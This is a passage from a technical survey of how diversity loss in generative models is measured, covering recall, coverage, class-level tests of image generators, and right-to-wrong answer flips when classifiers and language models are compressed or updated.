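Naeem and colleagues proposed drawing the balls around the real images instead, because real collections contain fewer outliers and the balls then stay the same for every generator under comparison. Each ball extends from a real image to its fifth-nearest neighbor among the other real images. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated image. Density, their replacement for precision, is the average number of balls each generated image falls into, divided by five. It can exceed 1 when generated images cluster where real images are most common.

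In the example on the line, if each ball reaches to the nearest real neighbor, only the balls around the real images at 0 and 1 contain a generated image. Coverage is 20%, and it doesn't change when the distorted image appears at 20. In the StyleGAN experiment, the outliers raised coverage by less than 2%.

Another advantage of coverage is that its expected value for a perfect generator is known. A real image is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbors, among real and generated images together, are all real. If the generator matches the data and both samples are large and of equal size, each neighbor is as likely to be generated as real, so this happens with probability 1/2^k. Expected coverage is therefore 1 − 1/2^k, or about 0.97 for k = 5, whatever the data. Recall has no such formula. When Naeem and colleagues compared two samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian distribution, recall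 was only 0.67, which could easily be mistaken for a sign of serious mode loss.

Their main test of mode dropping used artificial data with ten modes. A simulated generator began as an exact match to the data and then lost nine modes in one of two ways. When the modes disappeared one after another, recall and coverage both fell step by step. When all nine faded together while the first mode grew, coverage fell gradually throughout, but recall barely moved until the first mode held 90% of the samples, and it dropped suddenly only when the other nine were gone. The researchers found the same delay in recall when they repeated the test with MNIST digits, gradually replacing the other nine digits with zeros.

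The size of the balls again explains this. In a sample of 10,000 generated images, nine modes that share 10% of the total have about 110 images each. These images are far apart, so their balls are large and still cover the mode. Coverage drops because the balls around real images stay the same size, and many now contain no generated images. A real image in a faded mode now has nine real neighbors for every generated one, so the argument behind the formula for a perfect generator gives an expected coverage of about 0.47.

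Whether recall is wrong here depends on the question. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues defined it as the share of real images that the generator can produce, and until the nine modes reach zero, the generator can produce all of them. Someone could defend that definition if they want to know whether a behavior still exists, but would prefer coverage if they draw 20 images and hope to see more than one kind.

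Limbeck and colleagues, who proposed magnitude as an alternative to the Vendi Score, object to both recall and coverage. They took 100 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and gradually replaced them with images from one favored class, either removing the other classes one at a time or shrinking them all together. In their view, diversity declines at the same rate in both versions, so a good score should fall at the same rate too. Recall and coverage both fell faster when the classes were removed one at a time. When the classes shrank together, coverage hardly changed until about 70% of the images had been replaced. Magnitude fell at the same rate in both versions.

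The size of the neighborhood probably explains much of why the late response of coverage seems to contradict Naeem and colleagues. Limbeck and colleagues used ten neighbors, while Naeem and colleagues recommend five. When one class holds 70% of the images, the reasoning behind the formula gives an expected coverage of about 0.79 with five neighbors and 0.95 with ten. The number of neighbors, which papers mention in passing, can therefore strongly affect how much diversity a generator appears to lose.

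The demand that both versions score the same is more questionable. After 500 replacements, emptying the classes one at a time has eliminated five of them. Thinning has removed about 56 of the 100 images from each of the nine classes, but all ten classes are still there. The difference matters a great deal to a user who wants pictures of ships if ships are among the eliminated classes. A score that falls equally in both cases hides this difference, while recall and coverage, which fall faster when whole classes disappear, at least reflect that loss.

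### Testing the scores themselves

By the mid-2020s researchers had published several more pairs of scores, each meant to fix a fault in earlier ones. In *Position*, whose full title calls all current fidelity and diversity metrics flawed, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested whether these fixes worked. They collected failures reported in earlier papers, added some new ones, and turned them into 15 simple checks with pass marks that a program could apply. They then ran every check on six pairs of scores. The six diversity scores were Kynkäänniemi's recall, Naeem's coverage and four later variants.

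Each check uses artificial data with a clear right answer. In the mode-dropping checks, the real data have ten modes and the generator loses up to nine of them, either one by one or all together, as in Naeem's test. The researchers used 1,000 real and 1,000 generated points in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions, and averaged the results over ten runs. To pass, a diversity score had to end at least 0.2 below its starting value. It also had to be down at least 0.1 halfway through when modes disappeared one by one, or 95% of the way through when they faded together. In a third check, the generator starts with one of five real modes, adds the other four, and then adds five invented ones. A diversity score should rise as the real modes are added and stay high afterward. In the fourth, which the paper calls mode collapse, the real data have two separate modes and the generator covers both with a single broad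 one.

| Check | Recall | Coverage | All six diversity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modes disappear one by one | pass | pass | 4 of 6 pass |
| Nine modes fade together | fail | pass | 3 of 6 pass |
| Real modes added, then invented ones | pass | fail | 2 of 6 pass |
| One broad mode in place of two | fail | fail | 0 of 6 pass |

Coverage probably failed the third check because the invented modes took half of the samples. That left fewer generated points for each real mode and more empty balls, even though no real mode was missing. Only probabilistic recall passed the first three checks. This 2023 variant gives every ball the same radius and estimates a probability instead of testing whether a ball contains a point. It failed many other checks, including one in which the two distributions differ greatly in one dimension and match in all the rest. None of the six diversity scores passed that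 check.

Räisä and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that artificial data are unrealistic. They reply that simple data isolate one fault at a time, and that a score that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. The second is that some checks may be irrelevant or badly designed. They reply that every score failed so many checks that a large number of the checks would have to be wrong. The third is that an imperfect score can still be useful. They largely accept this, but insist that users need to know the imperfections. They advise against using any of these scores to judge whether a generator is good in absolute terms, as opposed to better than another one.

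These answers are convincing on the title claim, but the pass marks are lenient for rare behaviors. A score can pass the first check by falling 0.1 when about half the modes are lost and 0.2 when nine in ten are lost. Passing does not show whether the score would change noticeably if one mode in ten were lost, let alone one in a thousand.

### Missing modes, shrunken modes and small samples

A low diversity score can mean that some kinds of image are missing or that all kinds are present but vary little within each kind. Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2025), in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models*, measure these two problems separately. Their first measure, recall cross-entropy, is the average over real images of log(f_R(x)/f_G(x)), where f_R(x) and f_G(x) are the densities of real and generated images around an image x. It is large when the generator rarely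 produces images similar to some of the real ones, as happens when it has lost a mode. The second, recall entropy, is the entropy of the generated images minus that of the real ones. It falls when generated images cluster more tightly. Both measures estimate density from the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbor, so they need no class labels. The paper also defines a third measure, for precision.

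Fox and colleagues tested the measures on two kinds of loss. First, they raised the guidance setting of an ImageNet generator, which makes pictures more typical of the requested class and less varied. Recall entropy fell clearly, while coverage and recall cross-entropy hardly changed. Then they started with generated images of all 1,000 ImageNet classes and removed 100 classes at a time until 100 were left. Coverage and recall cross-entropy changed substantially, while recall entropy stayed roughly level. The Fréchet distance that underlies FID also changed as classes were removed, but because it is a single number, it can't distinguish a loss of diversity from a loss of quality.

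*CADMA* (2026) starts from the same problem, that two generators with similar recall can fail in different ways. It likewise reports separate scores for mode dropping and mode collapse, along with an overall coverage score. It also notes that researchers use these two terms inconsistently, which makes results from different papers harder to compare.

Recent work has also examined how sample size affects diversity scores. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) starts from the well-known fact that a finite sample underestimates entropy on average. For a distribution over r outcomes and a large sample of size n, the shortfall is about (r − 1)/(2n) nats. For example, a uniform distribution over 1,024 outcomes looks like one over about 920 outcomes in a sample of 5,000 and about 970 in a sample of 10,000. Farnia and colleagues prove that the expected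 logarithm of the Vendi Score likewise never falls as the sample grows. On three collections of real photographs, the score was still rising at 20,000 images, about the most for which the exact calculation is practical.

An evaluator who scores an old generator on 5,000 images and a new one on 10,000 may therefore report a gain in diversity when there is none. Using equal sample sizes removes this error. But even then, Farnia and colleagues found that leading generators scored well below held-out real photographs. They suggest this is partly because the training set is also a finite sample, with less variety than the world contains. The mathematics supports the direction of this effect but doesn't establish how much of the gap it explains. Training may also lose variety. Arora and Zhang point to a theoretical result that a GAN's training can come close to its optimum while the GAN produces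 only a limited number of distinct images.

### What a perfect score would leave out

Aggregate scores are still worth improving despite these faults. Scores such as recall and coverage need no labels, so they work on faces, bedrooms and other collections whose modes nobody has listed. They can also detect a loss that nobody thought to look for, and they are practical on a large scale. Sajjadi and colleagues compared seven types of GAN and one other kind of generator, each with 100 different settings. That made 800 models, too many to inspect carefully by eye.

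But suppose recall had no faults and gave the exact share of the real data that a generator can produce. For a generator trained on ImageNet with equally common classes, a recall of 0.95 could mean that it has lost 50 of the 1,000 classes, in any of about 10^85 combinations. It could also mean that the generator has kept every class but lost the most unusual 5% of images in each. If a later version scored 0.96, it could have regained 30 of the lost classes and lost 20 others.

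Calculating recall or coverage produces the information that the final score leaves out. Both scores are averages over real images, and the program determines whether the generator covers each image before it takes the average. Fox and colleagues point out that their scores are also sums of contributions from single images, which a researcher can sort to find the modes that a generator handles badly. Sorting the results by class requires labels for the reference images and a saved result for each image, not only the average.

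## Class by class: what image generators leave out, 2019–2026

Every photograph in ImageNet carries one of 1,000 class labels, so researchers can check a generator class by class. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, did this by training a classifier on a generator's images and testing it on real ones. If the generator draws spatulas that are as realistic and varied as real spatulas, a classifier that has seen only those drawings should still recognize a real one. The test has three steps:

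1. Replace every photograph in the ImageNet training set with a generated image of the same class.
2. Train a standard image classifier on the generated images alone.
3. Test it on real photographs, and compare its accuracy with that of the same classifier trained on real photographs.

The accuracy in the last step is called the classification accuracy score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the classifier's first guess is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among its first five guesses.

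Replacing real photographs with images from BigGAN-deep, a version of BigGAN, lowered top-1 accuracy from 73.09% to 42.65%, a relative drop of 41.6%, and top-5 accuracy from 91.47% to 65.92%, a relative drop of 27.9%. The paper's abstract swaps the two relative drops. VQ-VAE-2, a different type of generator, had a much worse Inception Score and FID than BigGAN-deep but higher top-1 and top-5 accuracy. Lower truncation values in the table restrict BigGAN-deep to its more typical images.

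| Training images | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 331.8 | 2.47 | 73.09% | 91.47% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 43.4 | 38.05 | 54.83% | 77.59% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 109.4 | 11.78 | 42.65% | 65.92% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 214.6 | 7.42 | 39.07% | 62.97% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 339.1 | 20.75 | 5.11% | 13.24% |

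A classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images (at truncation 1.5) misclassified every real photograph in four classes (hot-air balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas). A classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's images got some photographs right in every class, and was more accurate than the BigGAN-deep classifier in 87.6% of classes. Yet BigGAN-deep had the better Inception Score and FID. This evidence falls just short of the strongest grade because it compares two different systems.

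The two scores also penalize VQ-VAE-2 for changes its encoder and decoder make to images, separately from any missing classes. When Ravuri and Vinyals passed real photographs through the encoder and decoder, the copies looked nearly identical to the originals and were almost as useful for training a classifier (69.90% top-1). Yet the copies had an Inception Score of 203.9 and an FID of 8.69, both worse than BigGAN-deep's at truncation 1.0.

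Comparing truncation settings avoids this objection because the generator stays the same. Lowering truncation from 1.5 to 1.0 improves both the Inception Score and FID, but top-1 accuracy falls by 3.6 points. At 0.2, the Inception Score is higher than that of real photographs, yet the classifier correctly labels only one real photograph in twenty. FID is worse at that setting, so it does reflect the loss. The Inception Score misses it because the lost variety is within classes. Ravuri and Vinyals broke the results down by class only at 1.5, so the comparison doesn't show which classes lost the most accuracy.

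BigGAN-deep may still produce balloons despite an accuracy of zero, since it generates an image for any class label it is given. Its balloons may be distorted, too much alike, or easily mistaken for another class, and someone has to look at them to find out. With only 50 test photographs per class, the true accuracy could also be as high as about 6%. High scores can mislead too, because a generator that had memorized its training photographs would score exactly as well as real data, and one that mixed realistic images with recognizable noise could come close.

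### Objects missing from scenes

A label such as "church" describes little of what a photograph contains, so *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* compares scenes object by object. The researchers used a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes, to compare the average area that each class covered in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images. Two random samples of real bedrooms differed only slightly, so sampling noise doesn't explain the large gaps between generated and real images.

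A Progressive GAN, a design from 2018, left out people, cars and fences when trained on photographs of churches. The same design left out people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several types of furniture when trained on bedrooms, and coffee tables and ottomans when trained on living rooms. The church generator left out people even though they are more common than fountains in the real photographs, so rarity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

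The researchers also applied the FID formula to the object areas to get a single score, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance. For bedrooms, it was 428.4 for an older GAN, 85.2 for the Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, compared with 5.6 between two samples of real photographs. StyleGAN scored by far the best of the three, but the object-by-object comparison shows that it still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. This is evidence of the weakest grade because the score correctly shows that a gap remains but doesn't identify the missing objects.

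Area is an imperfect measure because it shrinks whether the generator draws fewer people or smaller ones. The segmentation network might also fail to recognize a badly drawn person, who would then count as missing. To tell omission from bad drawing, the researchers took real photographs of the underrepresented objects and looked for the closest picture the generator could make.

Searching over all the generator's inputs didn't work. With 15 layers, the search failed even on pictures that the generator had made itself. So the researchers split the generator G into its early layers, g₁ to gₙ, and the remaining layers, G_f:

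G(z) = G_f(gₙ(... g₁(z)))

Here z is the random input. Anything G can produce, G_f can produce as well, because its input can be whatever the early layers would have passed on. If no input to G_f gives a good copy of a photograph, then G can't produce that photograph either. The resulting method, layer inversion, works as follows:

1. Train a second network to estimate the z that would produce a given picture.
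2. Pass this estimate through the early layers to get a starting point.
3. Adjust the values that enter G_f until its picture is as close as possible to the photograph.

This search was more than 99% accurate on the generator's own pictures. On real photographs, large human figures and fences disappeared from the reconstructions. The generator left these objects out instead of drawing them badly, which helps explain how its average visual quality could stay high, since a church with no people in front of it still looks realistic.

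Layer inversion is a more direct test than sampling of what a generator cannot produce, because it doesn't require waiting for a rare output. But a failed inversion doesn't prove inability. The search favors small adjustments to its starting point, so it could miss a good reconstruction, and it may fail on photographs even if it works on the generator's own pictures. The finding about omission is also based on examples, not on a count of how often each kind of failure occurred.

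### Comparing 32,000 learned concepts

People can ask a text-to-image model for almost anything, so a list of 1,000 classes or 336 objects covers only a small part of what they may want. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) instead learned the list with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes its input as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally, each entry corresponds to one recognizable concept, such as a palm tree or the texture of wood. They trained a dictionary of 32,000 entries on the features that DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, computes for ImageNet photographs.

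They then took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a huge web collection on which developers have trained many text-to-image models. Four models drew a picture for each caption: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. For each concept k, the researchers compared its average activation in the generated images, m_gen(k), with its average in the real ones, m_real(k). They call the result the energy difference:

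δ(k) = σ(m_gen(k) − m_real(k)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

A value of 0.5 means the averages are equal. The researchers call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9.

These thresholds don't test for absence. If a concept has an average activation of 1 in the real images and never appears in the generated ones, δ is σ(−1), or about 0.27, so the concept doesn't count as suppressed. The real average has to be around 2 before total absence crosses the threshold. But if the average drops from 10 to 7, δ is about 0.05, and the concept counts as suppressed although most of its activation remains.

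The suppressed concepts included bird feeders in Kandinsky, glossy DVDs in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and areas of solid white on documents in all four models. Kandinsky also failed to draw a pan that the other three drew correctly. Wood backgrounds, palm trees and dark shadows under animals were exaggerated. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had similar gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 between their δ values. Version 1.5 correlated less with PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46). Rare concepts tended to show larger errors than common ones.

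Bohacek and colleagues report the skewness of each model's δ values, which is negative when the longer tail is on the suppressed side. It was −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, −0.40 for both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt, and −0.23 for Kandinsky, so all four models leaned toward leaving concepts out. The paper doesn't report how many concepts each model suppressed, and skewness doesn't show this.

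To check whether better prompts would help with two of the suppressed concepts, bird feeders and DVDs, the researchers had a language model write 50 prompts for each, generated five images per prompt and inspected the results. Kandinsky sometimes drew a string or a holder but generally failed to produce a whole bird feeder, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw one. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generally failed to draw DVDs, which Kandinsky could draw. The prompts were therefore not at fault, since each set worked on one of the models. However, 250 images per concept are too few to rule out a success rate of around 1%.

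The study also compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses people's choices between pairs of outputs. The DPO version had a lower median distance from the real images across all concepts, but the researchers published no list of the concepts it gained and lost.

Their results don't fit any of the three grades of evidence because they identify missing or scarce concepts without comparing these gaps with a diversity score that rose, stayed flat or fell.

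### Rare attributes from one version to the next

Comparing successive versions of a model can show whether an attribute has become rarer. Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, did this with a method for finding attributes that a model seldom expresses. It also uses a sparse autoencoder, but trains it on the internal activations of the image generator, not on the features of a separate vision network. For one prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", the method works roughly as follows:

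1. Generate 5,000 images and record the model's internal activations.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations.
3. For each learned feature i, compute νᵢ, the share of images in which it is active, and dᵢ, how far the images that activate it lie from the average image. Rescale both to run from 0 to 1.
4. Rank the features by dᵢ(1 − νᵢ), remove near-duplicates and have a language model name those at the top.

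The score combines rarity and distinctiveness because rarity alone finds mostly noise. Among the top features for the doctor prompt, 62.5% had no recognizable meaning when ranked by rarity alone, compared with 20% when ranked by the combined score. The method also needs many images. The share of top features that were interpretable rose from 10% with 100 images to 50% with 1,000 and 80% with 5,000. One prompt takes about 72 minutes on a single high-end graphics processor, most of it spent generating the images.

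Two vision-language models checked images for the attributes that RAIGen found. Averaged over prompts for ten professions, the attributes appeared in 20.5% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 19.4% of those from its larger successor SDXL. In a separate test, 25 people counted how often such attributes appeared in sets of ten images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Across five professions, the counts ranged from 0.7 images out of ten for CEOs to 2.6 for sheriffs. Some of the attributes were socially important, such as female doctors, but others were not, such as cats and dogs, a rare attribute in SDXL's images for "assistant".

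Although the averages were similar, some individual attributes differed between versions. For the doctor prompt, Sreelatha and colleagues pooled the rare attributes from three versions of Stable Diffusion, then checked 1,000 images from each version for every attribute in the pool. Version 1.4 produced very few female or Black doctors, and version 2.1 partly corrected this. But sepia tones, vintage clothing and outdoor settings, which appeared in version 1.4, had almost vanished in SDXL. Clinical offices had replaced most of the bookshelves and hospital corridors, while poses such as crossed arms stayed about as common as before.

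This turnover resembles the middle grade of evidence, in which the score stays flat. The match is loose because each model's average covers ten professions and its own list of attributes, while the detailed comparison covers only doctors.

Another experiment shows that making outputs more even doesn't restore every missing group. By default, 95.6% of the doctors that SDXL drew and 87.0% of the managers were White. The researchers added a negative prompt, which tells the model what to avoid, to reduce the share of White people. That share fell, but most of the increase in other groups was in images of Black people, and images of East Asian people rose only modestly. Entropy over these groups would almost certainly have gone up, but the increase would have greatly overstated the gain for someone who wanted the model to depict East Asian doctors.

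### Searching for prompts with missing variants

RAIGen examines prompts that someone has already chosen. *MINETHEGAP* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts for which an image model leaves out variants that a user might reasonably expect. Given "a photo of a nurse", for example, a language model writes 15 more specific versions that vary details such as gender, style or surroundings. The image model draws 15 pictures from the original prompt. CLIP, a network that places text and images in a common space, then measures the similarity S between every version and every picture.

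For each version, the method finds the most similar picture. If that picture is a poor match, the version is probably missing. The "missed visual concepts" score is the fourth-lowest of these 15 best matches. A second score does the same in the other direction and detects pictures that match none of the versions. The final score is the average of the two, divided by the average of S. A lower value means a narrower set of pictures.

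A genetic algorithm uses this score to search for the prompts that score worst. In each round it scores 15 prompts, keeps the five worst, has a language model write two altered versions of each, and adds five new random prompts. The search found, for example, that FLUX.1 Schnell drew only men for a prompt about scientists and, for another prompt, always put the dog on grass. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew only photorealistic pictures for a prompt where other artistic styles would have fitted.

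People mostly agreed with the score. In a user study, each of 40 pairs matched a random prompt with one the search had found, and in 36 of them a majority judged the random prompt's pictures less biased. The score also ranked professions in a similar order to US employment statistics on their demographic makeup, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 had the least biased score, followed by versions 2.1 and 3, and FLUX.1 Schnell had the most biased. The newer models therefore covered fewer of the expected variants. This ranking alone is evidence of the weakest grade, but Cohen and colleagues can also use the matches for individual variants to show a user which ones a model missed. The single score is much less informative because its missed-concepts part uses the fourth-lowest match, so three of the 15 variants can be absent without affecting it.

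Fifteen pictures is also a small sample. A variant that the model draws 5% of the time will be missing from almost half of such sets, even if the model can easily draw it.

### What each kind of list can miss

Ravuri and Vinyals could detect the failure on spatulas because ImageNet has a spatula class. It has no class for sepia tones or outdoor doctors, so their test could not have found the losses between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. The 336 object classes used for segmentation in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* have the same limitation. The paper's church reconstructions lacked some architectural styles, which the researchers noticed by looking at the pictures rather than from the segmentation statistics.

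Learned concepts can catch things that nobody thought to list, but they depend on the autoencoder and on the network that supplies the features. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis will miss a concept that DINOv2 represents poorly. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that every sparse autoencoder builds in assumptions about how a network encodes concepts, and that these assumptions affect which concepts the autoencoder can detect. If an autoencoder shows no change in a concept, it may be unable to represent that concept.

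In a test in *RAIGen*, the autoencoder missed some demographic attributes, including Black skin tone, when it had 1,280 features at the level the method examines, but found them when it had 2,048. The average presence of the discovered attributes was 0.15 in both cases, so that average did not reveal the omissions. A standard sparse autoencoder, which lacks RAIGen's nested levels of detail, split one concept into separate features for the left eye and the right eye, and both counted as rare attributes.

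Someone also has to name the learned concepts, and a wrong name would lead an evaluator to report the loss of the wrong thing. Bohacek and colleagues showed a vision-language model a photograph of a ring on a wooden surface, with a heatmap marking the wood. The model described the ring, and it gave the correct answer only after they masked the rest of the picture.

RAIGen also misses attributes that the model does not represent, because it defines a rare attribute as one with a probability above zero. To see what this leaves out, Sreelatha and colleagues had a language model propose attributes that people might expect, such as Hispanic teachers or non-binary cashiers. These appeared in only 2.1% of the images for professions, about a tenth as often as the attributes RAIGen had found. A list based on outside knowledge and a list learned from the model therefore reveal different gaps, and an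 evaluator who has the resources for both should use both.

All the images came from prompts that didn't mention the expected attributes, so they don't establish the researchers' conclusion that the model fails to encode these attributes at all. Cohen and colleagues found that the same model did draw a missing variant when they used it as the prompt. FLUX.1 Schnell drew only men when the prompt left gender open, but it could produce female scientists of different ages and races. Variants missing under an open prompt show a model's default behavior, which matters to users who don't think to ask for more.

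If a model fails to produce something even when explicitly asked, as Kandinsky did with bird feeders, that is stronger evidence that it can't, but it isn't conclusive either. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that directly changing a model's internal activations can produce concepts that prompts don't.

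## Same accuracy, different answers: compressed and updated models, 2019–2026

Accuracy, the share of test items a model gets right, can hide losses in the same way as coverage, because a change in accuracy also equals gains minus losses. Here a behavior is a correct answer to a particular item. Every test item has a right answer, so researchers can list which correct answers a model gained and lost.

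### What pruned classifiers forget

Pruning shrinks a neural network by setting some of its weights to zero. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for the classes and images that pruning harms most. They removed 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the weights of ImageNet classifiers, training 30 networks at each level, and compared them with unpruned networks.

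For each class, they subtracted a network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class, so that a general decline would not count. They then compared the pruned and unpruned groups with Welch's t-test, which tests for a difference in means without assuming equal variances, and flagged a class if the p-value was at most 0.05. They also recorded each image for which the two groups' most common labels differed. The unpruned networks had an average accuracy of 76.68%.

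| Weights removed | Drop in accuracy (points) | Classes flagged (of 1,000) | Images with a changed label (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.22 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 0.81 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 1.66 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 4.08 | 637 | 5,136 |

Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy by only 0.8 points, but accuracy on 170 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Some of these classes improved relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

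The figures for 30% are weak evidence, though, because chance alone would flag about 50 classes in 1,000 tests at this threshold. Hooker and colleagues also tested quantization, which stores weights with less precision. Its mildest form, 16-bit weights, lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points, yet the test flagged 58 classes and the label changed for 2,019 images. Differences of that size may mostly reflect chance variation between groups of networks, but chance can't explain the figures at 70% or 90%.

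The images whose classifications changed were mostly hard ones. Unpruned networks correctly classified only 39.81% of those that changed at the 90% pruning level. In a study with 85 volunteers, 43.55% of the changed images required a fine distinction, such as rock crab or fiddler crab, compared with 8.9% of the others. They were also more likely to show several objects (59.15% compared with 39.53%) or to have a wrong or inadequate label (20.05% compared with 8.90%). Some apparent losses are therefore disagreements with a doubtful label.

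In another experiment, networks judged whether celebrities were blond. Removing half the weights raised accuracy slightly, from 94.73% to 94.81%, but changed the label the networks most often gave for 638 images. With only two labels, each change either corrected an error or introduced one. Hooker and colleagues don't report how many changes were of each kind.

### Negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, did split such changes by direction. They call an item a negative flip if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong, and a positive flip if the reverse happened. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test items. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference in accuracy, so

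change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

Suppose an old model classifies 700 of 1,000 photographs correctly. The new model gets 50 of those wrong but gets 70 of the other 300 right. Accuracy rises from 70% to 72%, the difference between 7% positive flips and 5% negative flips. The same two-point gain could come from 2% positive flips and no negative ones or, at the other extreme, from 30% positive and 28% negative. Some papers divide the number of negative flips by the number of items the old model got right, which gives 50/700, or 7.1%. Retention is the remaining 92.9%.

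Yan and colleagues measured flips between ImageNet classifiers. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 cut the error rate from 30.24% to 25.85%, but 4.89% of the images were negative flips. By the identity above, 9.28% were positive flips, so about one image became wrong for every two that became right. Even the much bigger upgrade from AlexNet, an early design, to ResNet-152 had a negative flip rate of about 3%.

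To reduce these losses, they modified distillation, a method that trains a new model to imitate an old one. Ordinary distillation copies the old model's mistakes along with its correct answers. Their version, focal distillation, adds this penalty to the usual training objective:

Σ [α + β · 1(old model is right on x)] · D(new model's output on x, old model's output on x)

The sum runs over the training images x, D is a distance between the two outputs, and 1(...) equals 1 if the statement in parentheses is true and 0 otherwise. With α = 1 and β = 5, imitation counts six times as much on images that the old model classified correctly as on images it got wrong.

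Focal distillation cut the negative flip rate of the ResNet-50 upgrade from 4.89% to about 2.9%, while the error rate rose slightly, to between 26.3% and 26.5%. It also prevented some of the upgrade's gains. Positive flips fell from 9.28% to 6.82% in the version with the lower error rate, a larger drop than in negative flips. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks for each model cut the negative flip rate further, to 1.64%, but takes far more computation to run. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a later method that reduced negative flips while maintaining or improving overall accuracy when the new model also had to learn new classes.

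### How many flips come from retraining alone

Two copies of the same network make different mistakes if they start from different random weights, so some negative flips would occur even without a design change. Yan and colleagues measured this baseline by training ResNet-18 twice on the same data. The two copies had error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%, and the negative flip rate between them was 6.44%, higher than the 4.89% for the upgrade to ResNet-50. Two copies of ResNet-152, both 78.3% accurate, differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2% if the differences were evenly split.

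A more accurate model makes fewer errors, so it has fewer chances for a negative flip. To adjust for this, Yan and colleagues divide the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were independent. The result is 30.5% for the retrained ResNet-18 and 27.1% for the upgrade, so even after this adjustment the upgrade caused no more losses than retraining.

To blame a loss on a new design or a compression method, researchers have to show that it exceeds what retraining alone would cause, which is why Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks at each level. Losses within this baseline can still harm users. A person whose photo software no longer recognizes certain pictures is affected the same way whether the cause is a new design or a different random start. Some of these losses can be avoided, since focal distillation reduced the rate between the two ResNet-18s from 6.44%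 to 2.35%.

### Compressed language models

Developers often quantize a language model after training to make it cheaper to run. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared models quantized under six schemes with the originals on seven tests. Accuracy stayed within two points of the originals, but up to 13.6% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

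Compressing a model can correct almost as many answers as it breaks. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the margin, the gap in probability between the model's most likely answer and its runner-up. Small disturbances mostly change answers with small margins, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an average margin of 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones. One 4-bit compression scheme changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

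If a model with those rates starts at 60% accuracy, it gets 3.0% of all items wrong that it previously got right, and changes its answer on another 5.3% that it already had wrong. With four options, about a third of the changes to wrong answers would be correct by chance, and the actual share is usually somewhat higher. If that share is between a third and a half, the model gains 1.8% to 2.6% of all items, and accuracy falls by only 0.4 to 1.2 points.

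*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found the same cancellation in public records. It analyzed 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one test. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, while the median share of items that flipped in either direction was 12%. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different items right. In the most extreme case, a test with 198 questions, 17.17% of the answers went from right to wrong and the same share went from wrong to right. This case is not typical, because exact ties are more likely on such small tests. The median share of flips among the 145 was 7.2%.

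Newer compression methods do less damage. The median share of flips was 13.7% for mostly 2023-era models compressed by volunteers and 4.8% for one company's more recent releases. But the median change in accuracy shrank by the same factor, so flips were about five times as large as that change in both groups.

Compression has its own sources of noise. Some methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. In Singh's experiments, using a different random sample reversed which of two methods scored higher in five of eight comparisons. Restarting the software or changing how it groups requests can also flip answers. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who count only the flips beyond those that such changes cause.

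Readers usually can't check any of this. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. No one making these claims stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible, or released item-by-item results for the tests they relied on.

### New versions of language models

Updates to commercial models also mix gains and losses. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested three successive OpenAI models 50 times on each of 900 items: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions (SuperGPQA), 100 olympiad mathematics problems (Omni-MATH) and 300 prompts with precise instructions (IFBench). They counted an item as improved or worsened if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

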